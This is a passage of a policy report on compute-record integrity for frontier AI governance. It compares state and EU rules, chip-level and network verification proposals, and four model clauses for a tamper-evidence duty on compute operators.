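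Incident reporting rules partly protect the integrity of records, though probably not by design. Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident to a new state office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit. The state then has its own copy of the developer's account within days, so if the developer later changes the account, the two versions will differ. This works only for incidents that the developer reports.

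Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and five years afterward.

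The audit covers compliance with the duties on safety plans and transparency, so an auditor might reasonably never open a compute log, although she could usefully ask who can edit the training logs. The engrossed text also allows the developer to restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", so an auditor who read a log on the developer's premises in 2028 might have nothing to compare it with in 2030. A suitably prepared hash of the log would reveal no trade secret, but the act gives her no clear right to take one away.

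Illinois also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one. A report from an employee who knows that a run was bigger than was logged may be the best evidence that a record was false from the start. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it protects or retains | Words closest to integrity | Kind of rule on integrity |
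|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Adopted; these duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs of high-risk AI systems, for at least six months | "automatic recording of events" | Silent |
| Draft European logging standard | Not final at the last report, in June 2026 | Logs of AI systems | A clause on "log protection" | Too early to class |
| US Commerce proposal (2024) | Apparently never made final | Identity records of foreign cloud customers, for at least two years | "other methods to protect the availability, integrity, and confidentiality" | General principle |
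| California, SB 53 | In force | Unredacted safety documents, for five years | "retain the unredacted information" | Silent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Unredacted safety documents, for five years | "retain the unredacted information" | Silent |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Unredacted safety documents and audit reports | An assessment of "internal controls" | Silent, with an outside audit |

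The purpose of these laws helps explain why they don't address record integrity. Legislators wanted developers to explain their safety practices in public, and a published document is hard to change unnoticed because other people have copies. Compute records are confidential, so they lack that protection.

### Records that start in the chip

Researchers have been working on the harder problem of an operator that falsifies the record as it makes it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed to take the evidence from the chips. The system has three parts:

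1. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. An inspector can retrieve the snapshots later.
2. The developer saves enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how that run produced the weights.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number that inspectors don't know about.

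A snapshot that the developer cannot trace to a declared run would be evidence of a hidden run. Suppose an operator uses 8,000 of its 100,000 chips for a secret run, and each of those 8,000 keeps at least one snapshot from the run. An inspector who examined 50 chips at random would have about a 98% chance of finding such a snapshot. She could find it without the operator's job log, but she would need the developer's records to work out what the run had done.

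The design moves trust to the firmware, which has to withstand tampering by an operator who owns the chip, may have the tools and a motive, and can keep it in a locked building for years. Shavit also wanted the system to keep models, data and training settings confidential and not affect consumer devices. His proposal was a research plan, and some of its parts had not been invented yet. It divided the problem into narrower technical challenges, including a new version of "proof of learning", a method for showing that a particular computation produced a model.

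Later proposals would give the hardware a larger role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), which could compare a chip's memory with the job the operator declared. The comparison could be "zero-knowledge", meaning that the verifier would learn whether the two matched but not what the model or data contained. If a verifier instead reruns part of a job, the study suggests doing so in a data center that all sides trust not to leak information. For most methods, according to the study, it is hard to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

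### Records from the provider, the network and the supply chain

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and co-authors, treats record keeping as a task for the company that rents out the chips, alongside verifying customers' identities, classifying workloads (for instance as training or as everyday use of a finished model) and accounting for the computing used. Providers would then log nearly everything in the first table above, and could take much of it from systems they need for billing anyway.

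The approach relies on the provider being honest and separate from the developer, so it suits rented chips much better than a developer's own cluster. The paper also discusses regulating providers, which matters more the more closely a provider is tied to the developer.

Network evidence would depend less on the operator's own accounts. A verifier could compare the traffic samples proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* with the traffic that the declared jobs should have caused. Training spread across thousands of chips needs constant communication among them, so an operator that declared small separate jobs would have trouble explaining the traffic of one large run. The method requires a good model of normal traffic, and someone has to keep updating that model as training methods change.

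Cankaya and colleagues describe their hashes of a cluster's incoming and outgoing traffic as raw evidence of compute use. A verifier would still have to work out how much computing the cluster did between the two, probably by rerunning samples of the work, so the hashes would support a compute record but couldn't replace it.

Hardware location needs separate evidence because a job log identifies a chip by number, and only the inventory records where that chip is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. This is mainly meant to detect anyone assembling an undeclared cluster, but it would also expose an inventory that lists a chip in the wrong country. The checks depend on chip makers and buyers keeping honest sales records, and on inspectors being able to see the chips.

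### What exists already

Most of these systems are still designs. The 2025 studies mostly describe what devices could do, and none of the proposals for independent evidence seems to be in routine use at a commercial data center. Cankaya and colleagues' paper passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, but they say the field emerged recently. They also cite proposals for small chips that would monitor memory traffic and for tamper-proof enclosures around AI chips, which suggests researchers haven't settled on where the evidence should come from.

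Working versions of the tamper-evident log already exist, so an operator could put its job log into one without waiting for new chips. The regulator would still depend on the operator for the figures in the log.

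## How should a compute record rule be drafted?

A drafter first has to decide whether to specify now what counts as a protected compute record, or to write a general duty and let examiners and courts work out the details case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two approaches. He calls the first a "rule", which gets its content before anyone acts, and the second a "standard", which gets it afterwards. (His "standard" is a general principle like the CFTC's, not a technical standard like FIPS.) A rule usually costs more to write, because the regulator has to work out the details first. A general principle costs more to use, because each firm has to guess what it requires and each examiner has to decide the question again.

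The choice therefore depends on how often people will use a rule before it needs rewriting. In a simplified form, detailed content is worth writing when:

```
n × s > F
```

A detailed rule costs more to write but saves money each time somebody applies it, so it pays for itself only if it is applied enough times before it goes out of date. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra drafting costs $2 million and each examination that applies the rule saves $20,000. The rule pays for itself after 100 examinations, or five years if the regulator examines 20 operators a year. A clause that names an algorithm and needs replacing after four years would lose money, while one that states a result and lasts ten years would save $2 million after its drafting cost.

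Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily learn what it requires before they act. Late guidance makes most duties more expensive to meet, but it is useless for evidence renewal, because nobody can rescue a time-stamp after its algorithm has failed. This is a strong reason to set the renewal date in advance, even if the rest of the rule stays general.

### Can the regulator measure the result?

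*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. Technology-based rules prescribe how a firm must act, performance-based rules specify what it must achieve, and management-based rules require it to plan. Under US food-safety rules, which are management-based, a meat processor must identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor them and correct any failures.

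Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance-based rules work best when the government can measure the result cheaply, and that technology-based rules suit industries in which firms are alike and their technology is stable. They see the strongest case for management-based rules when neither condition holds.

Compute operators may use similar chips in any one year, but the industry changes its equipment quickly, so under their framework a rule that names a storage product would probably work poorly. How easily a regulator can measure compliance depends on the rule's aim. Changes to old records are hard to detect from inside the operator's own system but easy to detect once an outsider holds the log's root, so the drafter can make measurement easier by requiring operators to lodge roots with an outsider. The truth of a new entry remains hard to check, which favors a management-based duty for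 the metering software. The operator would have to identify where a false reading could enter the log and how it would notice one.

Coglianese and Lazer's model also suggests when a duty to plan would fail. If planning is expensive but a firm would gain from carrying out its plan, the government only has to require planning, because the firm will then act in its own interest. Massachusetts relied on this idea when it required companies to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. An operator that bills customers gains from accurate meters, so it would benefit from carrying out its plan. A developer whose own training run is just over a legal threshold may lose by carrying out its plan, in which case the regulator would have to enforce the plan as well as require it.

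Performance-based rules, however, can work poorly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor performance, as Coglianese warns in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017). His summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), uses the example of Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that recognized the laboratory test and cut its cars' emissions only then. Coglianese and Nash note in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the Environmental Protection Agency had sued makers of heavy-duty diesel engines in a similar scandal in 1998.

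An operator could rig record software in the same way, so that it detects an examiner's dummy record and keeps an accurate history of that record alone. The examiner should instead choose real records at random and check them against roots that the operator filed before it knew which ones she would choose.

The Regulatory Review essay also describes "tunnel vision", in which a rule serves one goal at the expense of others. Early child-resistant medicine bottles met their performance standard but were so hard to open that some adults left the caps off. Similarly, a rule that protected only existing compute records could give an operator a reason to make fewer records. A separate provision would have to state which records an operator must make and how often.

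All these predictions rest more on reasoning than on data. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, report on a workshop of officials and researchers and on a wider search that found no systematic studies comparing performance standards with other rules. In 2017, Coglianese still called the case for performance-based regulation "largely theoretical and conjectural."

### Is neutrality possible?

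A drafter who promises a technology-neutral record rule should specify which kind of neutrality the clause achieves. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) traces how policy documents adopted neutrality as a starting point and examines what it could mean. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) finds that supporters of neutrality use the term in several senses. A record rule might be neutral because it names no product, because it favors no existing product, or because it will still make sense after the products change. A clause could easily name no product but stop making sense after the products change, as partly happened with the SEC's WORM requirement.

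Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* calls the principle of technology neutrality "suboptimal and often self-defeating" and challenges the assumption that a law lasts longer if it describes general characteristics instead of specific technologies. A reply in the same law review, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of his analysis but blames some of the errors on courts that did not apply the principle faithfully. Both papers concern copyright, where courts must decide whether an old definition covers a new machine. A record rule has the same problem, because its drafter must choose general characteristics from the systems that exist at the time. The terms most likely to become outdated are "record", "change" and "original".

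### Four clauses for one duty

The four model clauses below are for comparison. Each assumes that another provision lists the compute records an operator must make and requires the operator to keep them for ten years.

- Clause A: The operator must keep each compute record in write-once storage and sign it within one hour, using SHA-256 as specified in FIPS 180-4 (2015) and ECDSA as specified in FIPS 186-5 (2023).
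- Clause B: The operator must maintain appropriate systems and controls to ensure that its compute records are authentic and reliable.
- Clause C: Throughout the retention period, the operator must be able to show an outside examiner every change to or deletion of a compute record made more than one hour after its creation, and to produce the original. The examiner must be able to verify this without trusting the operator.
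- Clause D: Clause C applies. The regulator must publish a list of methods that meet clause C and review it at least every two years. An operator may use another method if it first demonstrates that the method meets clause C. When the regulator sets a date for withdrawing a method, the operator must renew all evidence that depends on that method before the date.

Clause C excludes any system that the operator alone controls, although it names no technology. Coglianese and Nash (2003) cite an observation by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, that regulators sometimes write performance requirements that only one machine design could meet. Clause C avoids this because an operator could comply in at least three ways. It could keep the originals and deposit a root with an outsider every hour, send full copies to an outside custodian every hour, or use locked storage that another company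 controls. An operator that wanted to keep everything in-house could fairly object that the clause isn't neutral toward that design.

The table applies the same tests to each clause. It separates two kinds of falsification because the clauses perform differently on them.

| Test | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Clause D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody breaks the signature algorithm | Still requires the broken algorithm | Allows a switch but sets no deadline | Requires working evidence, but a breach may appear too late to repair | Requires renewal by a date, which may come too late after a surprise break |
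| Storage moves to a new architecture | Needs an interpretation or amendment | Adapts | Adapts if records still have originals | Adapts, but a new method must prove itself first |
| Management alters old entries | Management could replace the storage and sign again | Depends on the controls | Detects it | Detects it |
| Management enters false figures at the start | Misses it | May lead an examiner to the metering controls | Misses it | Misses it |
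| The operator fails and others take over the records | Works if somebody keeps the storage readable | Leaves the successor's duty unclear | Outside roots survive, but the originals may not | Same as clause C |
| The examiner has little technical skill | Easy but shallow check | Hard to judge | Easy with a tested tool | Easy, with a tool for each listed method |
| A small operator must comply | Buys a standard product | Cheap to start, uncertain to defend | Has to find or design a method | Chooses from the list |
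| An examiner must compare two operators' records | Same algorithms, perhaps different fields | Everything may differ | Everything may differ | Same proofs if both use one listed method, perhaps different fields |

### Does clause C already require renewal?

Clause C requires working evidence throughout the retention period, so a careful operator would renew its time-stamps even without the renewal duty in clause D. A supporter of clause C could therefore argue that the duty is unnecessary.

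But an operator with damaging old records benefits if the proof of those records lapses. It may prefer a penalty for poor maintenance to a finding that it hid a training run. Under clause D, the operator breaks the rule as soon as it misses the withdrawal date. If the regulator has set that date early enough, the old proof is still valid at that point, so the regulator can order the operator to renew it.

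Clause D fails if somebody breaks the algorithm in secret before that date, unless the regulator has its own copies of the original roots.

### Can a vague clause catch more lies?

Clause B, the vaguest of the four, may work better than clauses C and D when management enters false figures at the start. Under clause B, an examiner can argue that a meter is not an "appropriate" control if a team operates it to measure its own training run. She can't make that argument under clause C, which covers only changes made after the first hour.

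This advantage is limited because Clause B lets the examiner criticize the system but doesn't reveal that any particular figure is false, and the developer can dispute what "appropriate" means. A specific management duty would be easier to enforce. It could require the operator to separate the people who run the meters from those who run the training, to test the meters regularly and to keep the results.

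Outside evidence can supplement the records. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can sometimes project a result from inputs, as when it calculates carbon dioxide emissions without putting a detector at each plant. A regulator could similarly use chip purchases and electricity use to set a rough upper limit on an operator's total computation, but could not tell from them how much went into one model.

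### Would the list become the rule?

Clause D lets an operator use a new storage architecture before the regulator lists it, but few operators may want to. Their lawyers will prefer a listed method to one they would have to defend, and suppliers will build the listed methods as a result. Coglianese and Nash (2003) describe how voluntary codes of practice can turn into the prescriptive rules that performance standards were meant to replace.

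This is a drawback, but a less serious one than clause A's ban on substituting the better method. The regulator can also watch for the problem. If nobody has used an unlisted method for several years, the demonstration may be too expensive or the reviewers too cautious.

### What happens when the operator fails?

None of the clauses deals properly with an operator's bankruptcy. Clause C requires "the operator" to produce the original, but a bankrupt operator may have no staff to do so, and its storage company may cut off service over unpaid bills. If the records were lost, the roots in a regulator's files would prove only that they had once existed.

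The SEC's 2022 amendment offers a partial model. In its newer promise for cloud storage companies, the provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and agrees not to impede a trustee liquidating the firm. A provider cannot use this version if the broker-dealer needs the provider to decrypt the records. That condition would be valuable for compute records too, because no one could read an encrypted archive if the only key disappeared with the operator.

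A compute rule could go further and require an outside custodian to hold a prepaid copy, with the decryption key kept elsewhere. This would cost almost nothing for the job log of a 100,000-chip cluster, estimated earlier at 9 gigabytes over five years. Detailed chip readings take thousands of times more space, so the drafter might require outside copies only of job records and hourly totals.

### Examiners and small operators

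Even an examiner with little technical skill can apply Clause A, because she can compare the operator's equipment certificate with the text of the rule. But the comparison establishes only that the operator bought the right equipment. The operator may have sent half of its records somewhere else.

Clause C requires a less familiar check. Officials at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe said that inspectors used to hardware checklists found it especially hard to judge performance, and some participants thought the adjustment could take a generation. Verification software would make this easier, because it can compare records with a root and report whether they match. An expert would still have to determine whether fraud or a software fault caused a mismatch. The regulator also needs its own tested copy of the software, because otherwise the examiner would have to trust the operator.

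Clause C creates a similar problem for the small operator, which has to search for a method that complies. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) observes that performance standards can leave small companies guessing which technology would meet them, and that some neutral rules give examples for this reason. Clause D's list provides such examples.

This point matters less for compute operators than for brokers, because few compute operators are small by ordinary standards. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, even 1,000 chips cost $30 million. A company that spends that much can afford an anchored log, and the list mainly saves it from hiring a cryptographer to choose one.

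### Comparing two operators' records

If a developer splits a training run between two cloud companies and uses 6 × 10^25 operations at each, the total exceeds the Illinois threshold of 10^26, but neither company's share does. An examiner has to add the two records to see that the run exceeded the threshold.

If one company logs the operations its chips performed and the other logs the operations its chips could have performed at peak speed, the total of the two logs will be wrong. If the second company's chips ran at 40% of peak speed, it would record 1.5 × 10^26 operations when they had performed 6 × 10^25. Both logs could still have valid hashes, signatures and roots. The examiner also needs to know that both jobs trained the same model, so the records must identify it in the same way.

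Clause A fails this test, as it fails the others, even though common formats are one of the main arguments for prescriptive rules. It specifies the algorithms that protect a record but not the fields in the record. A separate provision should define those fields, including the unit of computation, the method of estimating it and a shared identifier for the model.

### Should the rule name any technology?

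A rule that names a technology makes it clear to operators and examiners what complies. An operator that must use SHA-256 can find out on the first day whether it complies, and it can't spend years arguing that its own method is appropriate. Suppliers can build to one specification, and examiners can learn one system. Some workshop participants also suggested that design standards might be better when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. Tamper-evident logs fit that description reasonably well today.

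Most of these benefits require a fixed method, but the method doesn't have to be in the regulation. An operator that uses a listed method under clause D gets the same certainty, and the regulator can change the list more easily than the regulation.

The need for a common format is a better reason to name something in the rule itself. A unit or a set of fields is useful because everybody uses the same one, so it still works after somebody invents a better one, whereas a hash function is useful only while nobody can break it. A drafter can therefore fix the unit of computation and the clock in the regulation and leave the hash function to the list.

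The main objection to naming algorithms in a rule is that the rule stays in force after they become outdated, as happened with the drug-order and tachograph rules. Requiring a particular method also weakens the incentive to look for a better one, which Coglianese and Lazer list among the disadvantages of technology-based rules. If every operator has to use the same algorithm, breaking it exposes every archive at once.

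Under clause A, the regulator at least knows which archives are at risk, because every operator uses the same algorithm. Under clause B, one operator might use SHA-1 and another an algorithm that its own engineers invented, and the regulator might not know about either. But an inventory of each operator's algorithms would give the regulator the same information.

The case for making clause C the core of the rule depends on the outside root. Coglianese concludes in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured". If clause C omitted the words "without trusting the operator", operators could evade it much as Volkswagen evaded emissions tests.

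### Two-track rules in use

Clause D is a two-track rule because it offers a ready-made method and lets operators demonstrate that another works equally well. Coglianese and Nash call a provision that allows such alternatives an "equivalency clause". The payment-card industry and the US government's program for approving cloud services have some experience with this kind of design.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data. The card companies founded the council that writes the standard, and they enforce it through contracts. Version 4.0, released in March 2022, introduced a choice between two ways of meeting most requirements. Under the defined approach, a company does what the requirement prescribes, and an assessor checks compliance with a set test. Under the customized approach, the company meets a stated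 objective in its own way.

One requirement covers log integrity. Its defined approach requires software that monitors audit logs and raises an alert if existing data change. Its customized objective is that nobody can modify stored activity records without causing an alert. This objective is close to clause C, but the alert goes to the company itself, so it offers little protection against dishonest management.

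The customized approach involves more work because the company has to document each control, analyze its risks, test it and give the evidence to the assessor, who then designs a test. An assessor who helped design a control is not allowed to assess it. Companies that certify their own compliance through a questionnaire, as many smaller merchants do, cannot use the customized approach. It is therefore mainly for large companies with security teams, which seems sensible for compute operators too.

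Since March 31, 2025, PCI DSS has also required companies to keep an inventory of their cryptographic methods, review it at least once a year and plan for expected weaknesses. The requirement resembles the inventory suggested for clause D, but it covers methods in current use and doesn't specifically address renewing old evidence.

The council does not appear to publish how many companies use the customized approach or whether those companies suffer fewer breaches, so it is unclear how well the two tracks have worked. Low use might mean that the approach is too burdensome, or that most companies are content with instructions.

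The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for use by US agencies. Its established route relies on extensive written descriptions of how a provider meets each security control in a long NIST catalog. In March 2025, the program announced FedRAMP 20x, a second route based on shorter statements of security results called Key Security Indicators. Providers should demonstrate as many of these as possible with automated checks. One indicator is centralized, tamper-resistant logging.

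FedRAMP approved roughly a dozen low-impact services in 2025 in the first phase of its 20x pilot, and a second phase extended the pilot to moderate-impact services. The first approvals came within months, while the established route had often taken a year or more. This is good evidence that the new route can be faster, but there is little evidence on whether the approved services are more secure, because the pilot was small and attracted volunteers whose systems already suited automation.

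For record integrity, the automated checks matter more than the speed. They can run every night, whereas a written description can go out of date the next day. But the provider usually produces the data for these checks, so a compute regulator should run its own comparison against roots it already holds, especially when the operator is also the developer under examination.

### Why a US regulation must cite a fixed edition

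Clause A identifies the exact edition of each standard because federal rules largely require it. Under Title 1, Part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency can incorporate an outside publication by reference, which gives the publication the force of law without reprinting it. The Director of the Federal Register must approve the incorporation, and the approval covers only one edition. To adopt a new edition, the agency must amend its rule, publish the change, obtain approval again and usually invite public comments.

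This restriction is justified because people need to be able to find out what the law requires, and an outside body should not be able to change their legal duties by publishing a new edition. Without the restriction, a committee could make a compute operator's whole archive unlawful at once.

A drafter can reduce the delay in several ways. The regulation can set a minimum and allow anything stronger, as the health-record rule did with SHA-1, but a fixed minimum also becomes outdated. In 2020, the US health department adopted a more flexible process for other health-technology standards. Developers could voluntarily use newer versions that the department had approved after public comment. The regulation continued to cite the old versions, so companies that were slow to upgrade didn't have to.

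Clause D takes a third approach, in which the regulation states the required result and a list outside the regulation gives the accepted methods. Removing a method from the list has limited legal effect because clause C was always the underlying duty. An operator that still used the method could no longer rely on the list and would have to show that its evidence was still reliable.

The renewal deadline is harder to place outside the regulation, because it imposes a duty. An agency generally can't create binding duties through guidance, so a court might strike down a deadline that appeared only on a web page. The regulation should give the regulator express power to set withdrawal dates by published order, normally after a comment period. After a sudden break, US law lets an agency skip prior notice if it has good cause, but an operator could challenge that decision in court. Setting the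 dates years ahead is safest, because it makes emergencies rare.

Part 51 applies only to federal regulations. A state that wanted a similar list would have to check its own limits on delegating power to outside bodies.

### Who could maintain the list?

NIST is the obvious source for a list of approved algorithms. It publishes approved methods and the dates when they will be withdrawn, and it has no stake in whether an operator's records look good. But it has tended to allow long transitions, and its schedules mostly cover applying new protection, such as new signatures. A regulator that requires records to be kept for ten years may need operators to renew old signatures well before NIST disallows the algorithm for new ones. NIST also doesn't decide which arrangement of logs, roots and custodians would satisfy clause C.

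An industry council could act faster and would know the equipment, but PCI DSS is a limited precedent for one. The card companies that founded the PCI DSS council have reason to want merchants' systems to be secure, because fraud damages their business. A council of large compute operators would write the tests for its own members, some of which might benefit from weak tests. A formal standards body has wider membership and public procedures, but the same few companies would probably supply much of the expertise.

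The regulator should therefore control the list, since the public and the courts can hold it accountable for the contents. It could take algorithms and their latest possible withdrawal dates from NIST, and ask a small panel of independent cryptographers whether archives need earlier dates. Operators could propose methods and comment on drafts, but they shouldn't have a vote.

The regulation also has to say what happens if the regulator misses a date for reviewing its list of methods. Each listing could expire for new records after, say, four years unless the regulator renews it. Operators would then press the regulator to complete its reviews. But a budget dispute could delay a review and leave them with no listed method. A one-time extension of six months would give the regulator more time without letting it postpone the decision indefinitely. An expired listing should not by itself affect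 the validity of old evidence, because a missed deadline doesn't make a signature easier to forge.
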